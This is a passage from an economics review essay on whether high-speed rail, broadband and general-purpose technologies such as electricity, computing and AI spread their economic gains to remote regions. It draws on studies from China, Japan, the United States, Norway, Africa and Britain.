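| Urban districts | +277 million yuan | +871 million yuan |
| County-level cities | +548 million yuan | +554 million yuan |
| Counties | +108 million yuan | −283 million yuan |

The counties also lost residents, which reduced demand for local services. Counties with a station of their own lost 165 million yuan of service output, and those without one lost 299 million.

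There are two reasons for caution about these figures. Changes measured in yuan tend to be larger in larger places, so part of the difference between districts and counties may reflect their size. The growth in services also began before the railway opened. Services in the connected places, taken together, gained about 340 million yuan relative to the rest in the year before opening and about 310 million in the following year. If the railway had caused this growth, the gain should have increased.

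Rural counties did better in *High-Speed Rail and Local Agricultural Development* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which compares those that got a station with those that did not. Workers and land left farming after a station opened, but farm output held steady because agricultural productivity rose by 4.9 to 7.8 percent. Farmers rented more machines and switched to more valuable products. Local GDP and government revenue also rose, mainly because industry grew, and governments spent part of that revenue on farms and rural roads.

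Chen and colleagues checked their results with three instrumental variables, including a map of China's railways in 1961. The rise in GDP they find is hard to reconcile with the losses in the other two studies. Chen and colleagues, like Xiao and Takayama, find that industry in rural counties grew, so the disagreement is mostly about whether services shrank by more than industry grew.

### Why the studies disagree

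| Study | Places | Connection | Result compared with other places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | Chinese counties between big cities | Fast trains that did not stop | GDP 3 to 6 percent lower |
| Faber | Small Chinese counties | Motorway | Slower growth of GDP and industry |
| Koster and colleagues | Japanese municipalities outside city centres | High-speed station | Employment 10 to 40 percent lower |
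| Ahlfeldt and Feddersen | Three German counties between big cities | High-speed station | GDP 8.5 percent higher |
| Zhang and Gibson | All kinds of Chinese county-level unit | High-speed station | GDP unchanged or up to 3.4 percent lower |
| Chen and colleagues | Rural Chinese counties | High-speed station | GDP higher, farm output unchanged |

The counties Qin studied did badly because the trains did not stop there, but that cannot explain the other results in the table, since the other places all got a connection.

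**Size and distance.** Small places generally did worse than larger ones, but the effect of distance from a large city varied. Xu and Nakajima (2013), in *Highways and Development in the Peripheral Regions of China*, found that motorways raised industrial output and investment in county-level cities, except in those more than 300 km from a large city. By contrast, Yu and Jin (2023), in *The unintended economic impact of high-speed rail on China's non-core cities*, found that high-speed rail reduced service output in the 237 smaller cities they studied, with the largest losses in medium-sized coastal cities within half an hour of a megacity.

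These two results may both be right, because motorways carry goods and high-speed trains carry people. A factory near a big city can use a motorway to sell there, but a consultancy or department store near a big city may lose customers to the city once a train can get them there in half an hour. Qin and Xiao and Takayama also found that services, rather than industry, shrank in the counties.

Trains can still affect manufacturers. Hayakawa and colleagues found that travel time by train, but not by road, influenced which Japanese firms traded with each other, even though trucks made more than 90 percent of goods trips. They attribute this to firms needing to meet in person before they trade. Fast trains also let managers supervise distant sites, and in France companies used them to concentrate management at head offices.

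Koster and colleagues measured changes over 57 years, and Zhang and Gibson over at most eight. Firms can take decades to move, so a short study may miss most of the effect. Early gains can also fade. Hayakawa and colleagues cite a study of 150 years of Swedish railways that found towns grew strongly in the first 20 years after getting a railway and much less afterwards.

The size of the improvement may matter as well, since a modest one could drain a town that a larger one would have revived.

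The German counties' 8.5 percent gain may include activity that moved from elsewhere. Ahlfeldt and Feddersen found that output per worker rose with economic density, but this seemed to be because more productive workers and firms chose denser places, not because existing ones improved. The counties still gained, but Germany as a whole could have gained much less.

Koster and colleagues found that in Japan a station also lowered employment in neighbouring municipalities, so the lost jobs must have gone further away. Their evidence suggests that central and suburban municipalities benefited, with employment growing about 30 percent more than in the municipalities that got a station.

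### Does a station always help?

Local governments often lobby for a station because they assume it will bring jobs. The Japanese estimates are the strongest evidence that it doesn't always do so. Even a loss at the lower end of the estimated range, about 10 percent, means that some places would have kept a larger share of the country's jobs without a station.

A defender of stations could reply that the line will be built anyway, and that a place does better with a station than if the train passes through without stopping. In Xiao and Takayama's study, counties with a station lost about half as much service output as those without. Similarly, Hayakawa and colleagues' model predicts that under Japan's planned extensions, some unconnected remote areas would lose up to 25 percent of their jobs, while employment around a new station in Nagasaki would rise by about 10 percent.

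The study by Koster and colleagues does not directly test this reply. About 10 percent of Japan's municipalities have a Shinkansen line running through them, but only 5 percent got a station between 1957 and 2014. Most places without a station are therefore not on a line, so the study mainly compares places with stations to places away from the railway. In the three-region model, if the middle region has 20 or 25 percent of customers, it does better with a stop than with trains passing through, but not if it has 15 percent.

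In a column on the economics site VoxEU, Koster and co-authors suggest that a small region may still gain from a connection if it is highly productive and part of an international trade network. Such a region sells mainly to customers elsewhere, so it loses less when competitors can reach its local market more easily.

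## Complementary skills: why broadband paid off in some places and not in others

Economists have compared places that got or used the internet at different times and to different degrees. In the United States and Norway, the gains went mainly to places and people who already had the skills to use it. The evidence from Africa, China and Britain is more mixed. Fast internet might seem more useful to remote places than a fast train, because sending a message across a country costs about the same as sending it across a street. In the 1990s many writers expected the internet to bring customers and jobs to places that distance had held back. Frances Cairncross's *The Death of Distance* (1997) and Thomas Friedman's *The World Is Flat* (2005) popularised the idea.

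### Access, adoption and gain

A place has access to broadband when it can get a connection. It adopts broadband when its firms and residents use the connection, and it gains when that use makes them better off. Whether a place moves from one step to the next often depends on its complementary assets, which are the skills, firms, management and infrastructure it needs to benefit from a new technology.

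Suppose a firm could save 80 a year by buying its supplies through an online system. The connection costs 10 a year. Running the system costs 40 in a city, where programmers are easy to hire, and 100 in a remote town, where the firm has to bring them in. A city firm would gain 30 a year, and a town firm would lose 30. If the government made the connection free, the town firm would still lose 20, so only the city firm would adopt the system.

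Even when firms adopt broadband, local wages may not rise. If many skilled people nearby are looking for work, a firm can hire them without paying more, and its owners keep the savings. The same steps separate access from higher wages with AI, since a firm that can open a chatbot may not be able to make money with it.

### The 163 American counties that gained

Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, asked which American counties gained when businesses first invested in the internet, between 1995 and 2000. They used a commercial survey of 86,879 private workplaces with more than 100 employees. By 2000 most of these had email and web browsing, so the researchers looked at "advanced internet" use, which they defined as having at least two of seven kinds of application, such as online purchasing or customer service. They compared the share of workplaces that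 met this definition in each of 2,743 counties with the growth in average wages local employers paid.

Across all counties, advanced internet use was weakly linked to wage growth. In the average county, about 9 percent of workplaces used advanced internet, and wages grew only a quarter of a percentage point more over five years than in a county with no users. Wages rose by about 20 percent over that period.

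The link was much stronger in 163 counties that were already doing well in 1990. Each had more than 150,000 people and was in the top quarter of counties for income, education and the share of firms in industries that make or rely heavily on information technology.

| | 163 well-off counties | Other 2,580 counties |
|---|---|---|
| Wage growth, 1995 to 2000 | 28.6 percent | 20.5 percent |
| Part associated with advanced internet | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |
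| Remaining growth | 22.1 points | 20.3 points |

On these averages, advanced internet accounts for about 6.3 of the 8.1 points by which wage growth differed. Forman and colleagues say, more cautiously, that it explains over half. In the 2012 version of the paper, they describe the winners as 6 percent of counties, but 42 percent of Americans lived in those counties, so the gains were broader than the 6 percent figure suggests.

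Some of the 163 counties, including Madison County in Alabama and Kalamazoo in Michigan, invested heavily and still had below-average wage growth. The authors suggest that employers in such smaller cities could find workers without raising pay. Among metropolitan counties, they found that advanced internet was associated with higher wages only where unemployment was below the median. They found no link in the "rust belt", the old industrial states around the Great Lakes.

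Businesses may have invested most in places where wages were about to rise anyway. To deal with this, Forman and colleagues used four instruments:

- **Programmers elsewhere.** A workplace can adopt new software more easily if its parent company employs programmers in other counties.
- **Old network links.** Some counties had connections to ARPANET, the 1970s forerunner of the internet.
- **Telephone rules.** States capped the prices that local telephone companies could charge new competitors, and some did so earlier than others.
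- **Industry mix.** Some industries adopted faster than others across the country, so a county with many firms in those industries was likely to adopt faster too.

The industry-mix instrument is the least convincing. If finance was booming nationwide for other reasons, wages in counties full of banks would have risen even without the internet. The instrument also predicted investment poorly, and used alone it gave an average effect not statistically distinguishable from zero. The programmer instrument predicted investment better. The extra effect in the 163 counties stayed positive and statistically significant in all but one version of the analysis.

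They also checked whether internet use in 2000 was correlated with a growing wage gap in the early 1990s, before businesses had invested. It was not, and the gap began to widen in 1996. This rules out a long-running trend, but not another cause from the same years, such as the boom in technology shares. Two results count against the boom as the cause. Leaving out Santa Clara or San Francisco, at its centre, made little difference, and the well-off counties kept their gains until at least 2005, well after technology shares had crashed.

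The wage figures are county averages, so they do not show whether the gains went only to programmers or to skilled workers in general. They also do not account for housing costs.

*The Internet Is Everywhere, but the Payoff Is Not*, a Communications of the ACM article by the same economists, offers three explanations. Big cities have better communications infrastructure and firms that can afford large investments. New technology may raise the wages only of people with the skills to use it. Cities also have more of the specialists that firms need, such as programmers who know both old and new computer languages. The economists think each explanation probably contributes, but they cannot separate them with their data. They also point to a drain effect, because Wall Street banks can now reach investors in rural Iowa.

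### Broadband and skilled workers in Norway

Norwegian data show the role of skills more directly, because they record each worker's education and pay. The Norwegian government wanted broadband everywhere at the same price but had limited money, so municipalities got it at different times. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) uses the staged rollout from 2001 to 2007 as a natural experiment. The timing was mostly unrelated to earlier wage growth or local industry, although more urban places tended to get broadband sooner until 2002. The results held without the largest cities.

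Broadband had raised the employment rate of people with a college degree by an estimated 1.9 percentage points by 2005, and their hourly wages by an estimated 1.8 percent by 2007. Workers without a degree earned about 0.6 percent less, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The loss is clearer for people who had not finished high school, who earned about 1 percent less where broadband was available to everyone. The study finds that broadband helped people do complex, non-routine work and replaced some routine work.

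These estimates imply that the same network can raise average wages in one town and lower them in another. If 40 percent of a town's workers have degrees, a 1.8 percent gain for them and a 0.6 percent loss for the rest raise the average wage by about 0.4 percent. If only 15 percent have degrees, the average falls by about 0.2 percent. The two effects cancel out when a quarter of workers have degrees.

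Firms were also slow to adopt broadband once it became available. When the share of households that could get broadband rose by 10 percentage points, only about 2.3 percent more firms connected. Firms with many graduates and computers were slightly quicker to connect. Among wholesalers and retailers, for example, the figure was 2.4 percent for firms with more graduates than the median and 2.1 percent for those with fewer. The effects on wages differed much more, which suggests that in Norway skills mattered mainly after a firm had connected.

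Firms kept most of the gain, at least at first. Only about a fifth of the increase in what skilled workers could produce went into their wages. A town's employers may therefore have gained more than its workers, and some of those firms' owners probably lived elsewhere.

### Fast internet and jobs in Africa

*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) found that workers with little education also gained from faster internet. Ten undersea cables reached the continent between 2009 and 2012 and greatly increased the capacity of national networks. The study compared people living close to a main fibre-optic line with people slightly further away, before and after a cable arrived. Employment rose by between 2.2 and 7.7 percentage points more near the lines, depending on the survey, and there was little sign that jobs had simply moved from other places.

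Roodman (2024), in a comment with the same title, questioned how Hjort and Poulsen decided who had access. They counted people as connected if they lived within about 560 metres of a line, and compared them with people up to about 11 kilometres away. But most Africans with broadband get it through mobile phone masts, which reach much further than 560 metres. A line can also pass a village without serving it, and Roodman calls such places "digital flyover country". In one of the surveys, 3G mobile coverage in 2014 was lower in the "connected" areas than in the comparison areas.

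When Roodman redrew the zones to match real coverage better and corrected some locations, the average gain in employment fell from 3.6 percentage points to about 0.5. The new estimate is uncertain, with a range from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 2. Roodman also found that the rise in night-time light near the lines, which Hjort and Poulsen had taken as a sign of economic growth, was mainly due to a change of satellite. Fast internet may still have created some jobs in Africa, but the large gains in the original study now look doubtful.

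### Online shopping in Chinese villages

A connection can also help a place by making life cheaper. In *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce*, Couture, Faber and colleagues (2021) used a randomised trial to study the first nationwide programme to bring online trade to rural households in China. Because the places that got the programme first were chosen at random, differences between them and the others are unlikely to reflect which places were already doing well.

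The researchers found little evidence that rural producers and workers earned more. The gains came from a lower cost of living and went to only a minority of households, which tended to be younger, richer and in more remote places. Most of the benefit came from solving the delivery problems that had kept parcels from reaching the villages.

People who study only wages may miss this gain and underestimate how much the internet helps remote places. If a household earns 100 before and after the programme but its shopping now costs 95 instead of 100, its real income has risen by about 5 percent, even though its wages and the village's output have not changed. But villagers who gain only from lower prices are no closer to better jobs.

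### Rural broadband in Britain and the United States

The British government has paid companies to bring faster broadband to places they would not otherwise have served. Building Digital UK's *Superfast Broadband Programme Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the programme had created about 23,700 local jobs by the end of 2021. People who worked for firms in these areas earned 0.6 to 0.8 percent more an hour.

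Some of the local gain was economic activity that moved from other areas. After subtracting losses elsewhere, the evaluation estimates that the programme's third phase produced a national productivity gain of only £8.4 million between 2016 and 2021. The government committed more than £1 billion to that phase, although companies had finished only about half the planned connections when the evaluators collected their data. In an earlier evaluation, the research firm Ipsos MORI also judged that the local gains were probably "largely neutral" for the country.

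The agency nevertheless estimates total benefits of £1.76 to £4.57 for every pound of public money, because it also counts social benefits. House prices rose by £1,900 to £4,900 in the upgraded areas, which suggests that people valued the faster connection. This benefited existing homeowners but made homes there more expensive for first-time buyers.

In the United States, the federal Connect America Fund subsidised companies to serve rural addresses, but some places never got the access that the government had paid for. *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund* (2024) reports that only 55 percent of the subsidised addresses could get any service from the companies, and only 33 percent could get service that met federal requirements. Researchers who count all these addresses as connected will underestimate the effect of a working connection.

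Other American studies suggest that adoption matters as well as access. Oklahoma State University's *Rural economies found to benefit from broadband* reports that, among similar rural counties, only differences in broadband adoption explained why some grew faster. The researchers did not claim that broadband caused the growth, because a county with energetic leaders might both adopt faster and attract more employers. Georgetown Law's *Universal Broadband Summit Report* (2026) lists getting households online among the problems that remain even when there is money to build networks.

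Price is one reason people don't connect. *Employment Effects of Subsidized Broadband Internet for Low-Income Americans* (Zuo) examines the cable company Comcast's offer of cheap broadband to low-income families. It compares eligible with ineligible people, in places that Comcast did and did not serve, before and after the offer began. Internet use rose substantially, and eligible people became more likely to have a job and earned more. *Can affordable internet increase employment opportunities for low-income workers?* (Galperin, Bar and Chavez Penate, 2025) examines a federal discount that ended in 2024. Employment improved there too, especially among women, partly because a home connection made remote work possible.

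These two studies are about poor households rather than poor regions, and the people they follow may have taken jobs that others would have filled. Evidence on whole places is less encouraging. *Does Broadband Bring Jobs?*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, describes research by Michael Kotrous on Chattanooga, Tennessee, which has a very fast gigabit network. Kotrous used the synthetic control method, which combines data from similar cities into an artificial comparison city. He found that Chattanooga's economic recovery was typical of cities like it, so the network probably contributed little.

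### Remote work: the worker moves and the job does not

A remote town may gain from broadband even if its own firms make little use of it, because people with jobs in the city can move there and keep them remotely. Their employers and the value of their work may stay in the city, but their pay comes to the town. The town therefore needs fewer complementary assets, since the newcomers bring their skills and jobs with them.

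Whether they move depends partly on how often they have to be in the office. Suppose a city flat costs 350 a week in rent and each trip to work costs 10, while a home in a distant town costs 200 a week but each trip costs 60.

| Days in the office each week | Cost of living in the city | Cost of living in the town |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 500 |
| 3 | 380 | 380 |
| 1 | 360 | 260 |

The worker saves 100 by living in the city if the job requires five office days a week, and 100 by living in the town if it requires one.

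Delventhal and Parkhomenko, in *Spatial Implications of Telecommuting*, built a model of the American economy with 4,502 locations and matched it to where Americans live and work. Some workers in the model can replace time in the office with work at home, and how easily they can do so depends on their education and industry. The paper then makes remote work permanently more attractive and more productive, and calculates how people and jobs would move.

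Both moved within and between cities, in a pattern more complicated than a shift from large places to small ones. Wages became more equal across the places where people live, because people could reach more jobs from wherever they lived. The model also predicts a partial reversal of the "Great Divergence", the concentration of skilled people and their spending in certain American cities. Workers who could telecommute were better off, but those who could not were worse off.

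A town's average wage can catch up while its original residents lose. Suppose 90 residents earn 500 a week each, and 10 remote workers who earn 1,500 move in. The average wage rises from 500 to 600, although none of the original residents earns more. If the newcomers push rents up by 30 a week, every existing tenant is worse off. Some residents might earn more by selling to the newcomers, but if the model is right, those who cannot telecommute lose on balance.

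Delventhal and Parkhomenko found that the model's predictions are positively correlated with actual local changes in residents, jobs and housing costs since 2019. This supports the general pattern, but the pandemic also changed where people wanted to live for reasons unrelated to work, and a correlation does not confirm that the predicted effects are the right size.

Better broadband may increase remote work, though the British evidence is weak. Building Digital UK links broadband upgrades to a 9.3 percent increase in working from home in the areas that got them. That figure compares the 2011 census with the 2021 census, which took place during the pandemic, and Britain's statistics office advises against such comparisons. Traffic around business parks did not change significantly.

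### Is five years long enough to judge a network?

Forman and colleagues measured wages only five years after businesses began to invest in the internet. Firms may need longer than that to reorganise, and workers may need longer to learn new skills. The researchers accept that expanding access might bring more widespread gains over 20 to 30 years.

Early American data fit the idea that broadband's gains take time to appear. The US agriculture department's Economic Research Service compared counties that got broadband early with similar counties that did not. In 2002 job growth was 0.3 percentage points higher in the early counties, a statistically insignificant difference, but by 2005 it was 1.1 points higher. In Britain, companies built most of the subsidised connections in 2019 and 2020, and the evaluators' data stop in 2021, so many households may not have switched by then.

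By 2005, the 163 well-off American counties had stopped growing faster than the others, but the others had not caught up. Migration to the better-paid counties could still narrow the gap.

Waiting longer also makes it harder to tell what the internet caused. One of the African surveys averaged almost nine years between its "before" and "after" rounds, and Roodman points out that over such a long period, trends unrelated to the cables can dominate the result. In the United States, the company behind the survey that Forman and colleagues used reduced its scope after the technology crash, and in 2010 they knew of no replacement. Economists have better records spanning several decades for older technologies, such as steam and electricity.

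## Diffusion: whether steam, electricity and computers spread their gains in time

The 163 American counties that gained most from the early internet may simply have gained first. Other places might have followed once the technology reached them and people learned to use it. Economists call this diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to other people, firms and places.

Hopes that AI will help poorer regions often rest on the history of general-purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and computing, which find uses in most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The claim is that these technologies concentrate gains at first and spread them later. The Regional Studies Association's *superstar cities and left behind places* uses this pattern to explain why American incomes converged between 1940 and 1980, as electrical and mechanical technologies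 matured, and diverged once computing arrived.

### From concentration to spread

The claim has three premises:

1. *The pioneers gain first.* Few people understand a new technology, and they learn from one another, so the firms that develop it cluster and pay well. But the pioneers need not be the places that were already ahead. Kemeny, Petralia and Storper (2022), in *Disruptive innovation and spatial inequality*, found that the ranking of America's leading places for invention was fairly unstable between the age of electricity and the age of computing.
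2. *The technology becomes standard.* Training courses and ready-made equipment replace know-how that only a few people had. But a general-purpose technology keeps improving, so some of the work on it is always new.
3. *Production then seeks cheaper places.* Once any competent firm can use the technology, being near the pioneers matters less than low wages and rents. But the cheaper place may be in another country, and firms may move only the routine work.

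Diffusion also takes time. If another general-purpose technology arrives before the last one has finished spreading, poorer places may fall behind again before they catch up.

### Why young industries cluster and older ones disperse

Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg (2009), in *Spatial growth and industry age*, offer a theory of this sequence. They call an industry young when it is absorbing a radically new technology and firms learn a lot from their neighbours, and mature when the technology has become standard and there is less to learn.

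Suppose a firm earns an extra 30 a year from what it learns in a city, but rent and wages there cost it 20 more than in a small town, so it stays in the city. When the industry matures and the learning is worth only 10, the firm gains 10 by moving out.

In the full theory, places with very few jobs in a young industry grow fast because they can copy methods invented elsewhere. Among places with a moderate number of these jobs, those with more grow faster because firms learn from each other. The largest places slow down because land becomes scarce. In a mature industry, firms learn little from each other, so the fewer of its jobs a place has, the faster it grows.

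Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg compared this prediction with job growth in American counties:

| Industry and period | Age | Where jobs grew faster |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1900–1920 | Young (electricity) | Among middling counties, those with more manufacturing |
| Manufacturing, 1980–2000 | Mature | Counties with less manufacturing |
| Retail and finance, 1950–1970 | Mature | Counties with fewer of these jobs |
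| Services, 1980–2000 | Young (computing) | Among middling counties, those with more service jobs |

The same industry behaved differently at different ages, which suggests that the pattern does not come from a permanent feature of factories or offices. But the evidence covers only two technologies, and other changes could have contributed, such as motorways, which also made it easier for factories to leave cities after the 1950s. The data count jobs, not pay, so they cannot show whether workers in the places that gained factories caught up in income.

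### Steam and the gap between countries

Within countries, steam first moved industry out of the countryside. A mill that ran on a waterwheel had to stand beside a river, often far from any town. Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg cite research on how steam engines let American factories move to cities, where they could benefit from being near other firms. Rural places with good rivers permanently lost their advantage.

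The First Industrial Revolution ran from about 1750 to 1820 and began in the English Midlands. Kemeny and colleagues describe how world manufacturing concentrated in Britain, then developed across a central arc of continental Europe and in the north-eastern United States. The income gap between these industrial countries and the rest of the world widened sharply.

The technologies did spread eventually, and poorer countries have begun to catch up. But in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) cite evidence of this catch-up only for recent decades, more than 150 years after 1820. They also associate the divergence with electrification, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. These arrived in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, before steam's gains had reached most of the world, so researchers cannot say how long steam alone would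 have taken to spread its gains.

Whether a country caught up also depended on its institutions and other local conditions, according to the research that Kemeny and colleagues review. Most workers could not move to the industrial countries, so their main way to gain was for industry to come to them.

### Electricity and the American countryside

Electricity spread much faster than steam, but it still took decades to change the economy. The dynamo dates from the 1860s and the first power stations from the 1880s, but electricity transformed American industry only in the 1910s and 1920s. In the decade after the First World War, productivity (output from a given amount of labour and equipment) grew by 76 percent in manufacturing and 22 percent in the whole economy.

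Kemeny and colleagues used American patents from 1920 to 2010 to trace where inventors lived. They called a field of technology disruptive if it was growing quickly, combined with many other fields and had many uses. Disruptive patents became more concentrated during the 1920s, though one of their three measures rose and fell. These patents then spread out from the mid-1930s until about 1980. The least disruptive patents spread out over the whole 90 years, so the concentration in the 1920s does not simply reflect Americans moving to big cities.

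Patents show where people invent, but the gains from using electricity could go elsewhere. Rural America is a good place to look for these gains because it got electricity late. By 1930, 85 percent of non-farm homes had power, but fewer than 10 percent of farms did. A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country, so private companies saw little profit in rural lines. Cheap federal loans helped bring electricity to almost every farm by 1960.

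*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) uses the uneven timing of electrification to measure its effect. More than 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960, and farms near a plant usually got electricity sooner. The typical plant produced about ten times as much power as all the surrounding rural customers could have used, so companies probably didn't choose sites to serve farmers. Counties that got power early had also grown at similar rates before 1930 to those that got it late.

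In the short run, electricity increased farm employment and raised the value of land and homes, but it had little effect on local incomes or on businesses outside farming. Lewis and Severnini estimate that a typical farm household would have given up 24 percent of its annual income to get electricity. About 60 percent of the benefit came from better living conditions, such as electric light and pumped water, and the rest from more productive farming.

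The counties that got electricity early kept growing faster after everyone had it. By 2000 they had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs than similar counties that got it later. Farming grew in remote counties and brought other business with it, while suburbs replaced farms near cities.

This result is mixed evidence for the claim that gains spread in time. Electricity helped the countryside, but among rural counties, the effect of getting it a decade or two early was still visible forty years after the late counties had caught up in access. Some of the early counties' extra residents and jobs may also have moved there from the late ones.

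A power line did not guarantee a gain either. In *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues followed 41 communities and found that nearly half of households still had no connection up to ten years after the grid arrived, and that electricity use stayed low. Lewis and Severnini suggest that credit may explain part of the contrast with the United States, because American farmers could borrow to buy wiring and appliances.

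### A century of convergence between American states

From 1880 to 1980, income gaps between American states closed by about 1.8 percent a year, according to *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?* (Ganong and Shoag, 2017). At that rate, a gap shrinks to about a sixth of its size in a century. From 1990 to 2010 the rate was less than half as high, so halving a gap would take more than 75 years. Just before the 2008 recession, there was almost no convergence.

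Convergence slowed as computing took off, which seems to fit the concentrate-then-spread pattern. Ganong and Shoag instead attribute the slowdown to migration and housing. For most of the twentieth century, workers moved from poor states to rich ones, which brought wages closer together. Many of the migrants had little schooling, so average skill levels also became more equal across states.

Then housing in rich states became much more expensive. The table shows how much more people earned in the New York area than in the Deep South.

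| | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, wages | 38 percent more | 46 percent more |
| Lawyers, after housing costs | 39 percent more | 39 percent more |
| Janitors, wages | 84 percent more | 28 percent more |
| Janitors, after housing costs | 70 percent more | 7 percent less |

Housing took 21 percent of a New York lawyer's income in 2010 and 52 percent of a janitor's. Lawyers still gained financially by moving there, but janitors did not. Across the country, highly skilled workers kept moving to rich places while less skilled workers began to leave them, so migration stopped narrowing the income gap between regions.

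To test whether building restrictions were responsible, Ganong and Shoag counted state court cases that mentioned "land use". Between 1990 and 2010, incomes kept converging among states with few such cases but not among states with many. Their estimates imply a convergence rate of about 2 percent a year with the lightest regulation and 0.7 percent with the heaviest.

Slower convergence might have caused the restrictions, so they also sorted states by their court cases up to 1965, before the slowdown. States with more of these cases later saw a larger drop in convergence. A count of all court cases did not predict the slowdown, so the results do not just reflect a general rise in lawsuits.

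If Ganong and Shoag are right, much of the century's convergence came from people leaving poor places rather than from technology reaching those places. The century also includes the period when electricity was new and manufacturing was clustering, so economic activity was not spreading out the whole time. Diffusion may have contributed to the convergence, but the convergence does not prove that it did.

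Housing probably does not explain everything. Rinz and Voorheis (2023), in *Re-examining Regional Income Convergence*, compared each part of the income distribution across states and found that incomes had diverged within the top 20 percent since 1969. The top 5 percent accounted for 93 percent of the divergence, and the top 1 percent alone for more than half. Housing costs for low-paid workers cannot easily explain why the richest people in some states pulled so far ahead of the richest in others. A rise in what firms in some cities pay for the most valuable skills would fit better.

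### Computing and city-centred business services

Computing raised pay in large cities partly through business services, the firms that do work such as consulting or accounting for other firms. In *Urban-Biased Growth*, Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh (2022) studied why American wages grew faster in dense places after 1980. They found that the tendency of wages to rise with density had nearly doubled in strength. For example, if wages were once 3.5 percent higher in a city twice as dense as another, they would be about 7 percent higher after a doubling.

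The extra growth came entirely from large business-services firms that used a lot of information technology. A firm with 10,000 employees can spread the cost of a software system over many more people than a firm with 50, so cheaper computers and software help large firms most. Large business-services firms cluster in dense cities, so their gains went there. In the model, falling technology prices explain about 75 percent of the rise in the link between density and wages. That share depends on the model, but in this case cheaper technology helped big cities instead of spreading the gains as many would hope.

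Computing may also still be in its early phase. Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg date the start of electricity's spread to 1894 and of computing's to 1971, the years when each reached 1 percent use in the typical industry. Disruptive patents began to spread out in the mid-1930s, about 40 years after electricity's start. The same interval for computing ends around 2011, but Kemeny and colleagues' data stop in 2010, when disruptive patents were still concentrating. Their data therefore end too early to show whether computing followed the same pattern.

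### Where the jobs of 29 new technologies went

Job advertisements give a more recent and detailed record. Bloom, Hassan and colleagues (2021), in *The diffusion of disruptive technologies*, followed 29 technologies, including smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning, in four steps:

1. They collected two-word phrases that appeared in influential patents but not in ordinary English before 1970.
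2. They kept the phrases that company executives and investors often used when discussing results, and grouped these into 29 technologies.
3. They used early patents to find each technology's "pioneer locations", the few urban areas where most of the early inventing took place.
4. They searched for the phrases in job advertisements from 2007 to 2020, found 13 million that mentioned them, and tracked where the jobs were.

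California accounted for 40 percent of the pioneer locations, and the corridor from Washington to Boston for another 21 percent. The jobs then spread across the country, and a measure of their geographic concentration fell by 24 percent during a technology's first decade. Typical pay for the advertised jobs also fell, from about $70,500 to $60,600 a year, as salespeople, technicians and repairers joined the engineers.

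The later version of the study, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, covers 1,286 technologies and reaches similar conclusions.

| | 29 technologies | 1,286 technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | 13 million | 51 million |
| Low-skilled jobs | Almost evenly spread within 20 years | Pioneers keep an edge for 31 years |
| High-skilled jobs | Pioneers keep an edge for almost 40 years | Pioneers keep an edge for 45 years |

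Kalyani and colleagues calculated these durations from the ratio of a place's share of a technology's jobs to its share of all jobs. A city with 2 percent of all job advertisements and 4 percent of those for cloud computing has a ratio of 2. For the most important technologies, the pioneers' ratio began about 1.08 above that of other places. This gap shrank by about 0.03 a year, a rate that would close it after 34 years. The figures in the table come from the same calculation, done separately for low-skilled and high-skilled jobs.

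Following each technology over time, the researchers estimate that jobs of all kinds take 54 years to spread evenly across the country. The estimate rises to 82 years when they also compare older technologies with newer ones. Few of the technologies in the data are more than 30 years old, so estimates beyond 30 years assume that the trend continues in a straight line. The researchers saw no clear sign of the spread speeding up or slowing down over the first 30 years.

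Pioneering regions kept their edge mainly because they kept the work of researching, developing and producing the technology, while jobs that only used it moved out. Some work even moved towards the pioneers. Bloom and colleagues found that two large Detroit carmakers had shifted many of their job openings in self-driving cars to places such as Silicon Valley. Detroit lost these new jobs in its own industry because the technology had emerged elsewhere.

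Job advertisements do not show who got the jobs or whether they were local people. They also leave out jobs that the technologies destroyed. A town could gain a few advertisements that mention smartphones while its camera shop closes.

### A spread that takes fifty years

Gains that arrive in 50 years may be no comfort to a worker in a declining town. Kalyani and colleagues point out that most Americans work for less than 50 years. They estimate that someone who is 25 when a technology emerges will be 56 before the pioneers lose their edge in low-skilled jobs and 70 before they lose it in high-skilled ones.

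The objection is strongest for well-paid work, but other gains can come much sooner. Farm families valued electric light and running water from the start, even though their incomes barely changed. The gains from a technology will therefore seem to spread faster when judged by daily life than by good jobs.

People have also been able to move to where the gains are, as millions of Americans did before 1980. The figures for janitors show that moving now benefits low earners much less than it did. Slow diffusion may therefore do more harm than in the past, even if the technology spreads at the same speed.

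But long delays are not inevitable, and government action shortened the wait for electricity on farms. Private companies had left the countryside without power because they thought serving it would be unprofitable, yet Lewis and Severnini estimate that a line was worth its cost even with fewer than four farms per mile. Once federal agencies, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, stepped in, farms got electricity within a generation.

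### Would faster diffusion change the order?

AI is spreading faster than electricity or computers did. Appel and colleagues note that electricity took over 30 years to spread from cities to farms. The personal computer reached the mass market in 1981 and took 20 years to reach most American homes. AI took two years to reach a level of use that the internet reached in about five, and by 2025, 40 percent of American employees said they used it at work. Appel and colleagues expect AI to follow the familiar pattern of early concentration, but on a shorter timescale.

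If every stage sped up equally, the stages would keep the same order but take less time. If the process were five times as fast, the pioneers' 45-year edge in high-skilled jobs would last nine years, and the worker who was 25 at the start would be 34 at the end.

The stages may not speed up equally, because use and development spread for different reasons. People can start using a chatbot as soon as they have an internet connection. The people who develop AI cluster to learn from one another, and in Desmet and Rossi-Hansberg's theory they will do so for as long as there is much to learn. If AI keeps improving quickly, its developers will still have much to learn, however many people use the product. Use could then even out between regions within a few years while the best-paid jobs stay where they are.

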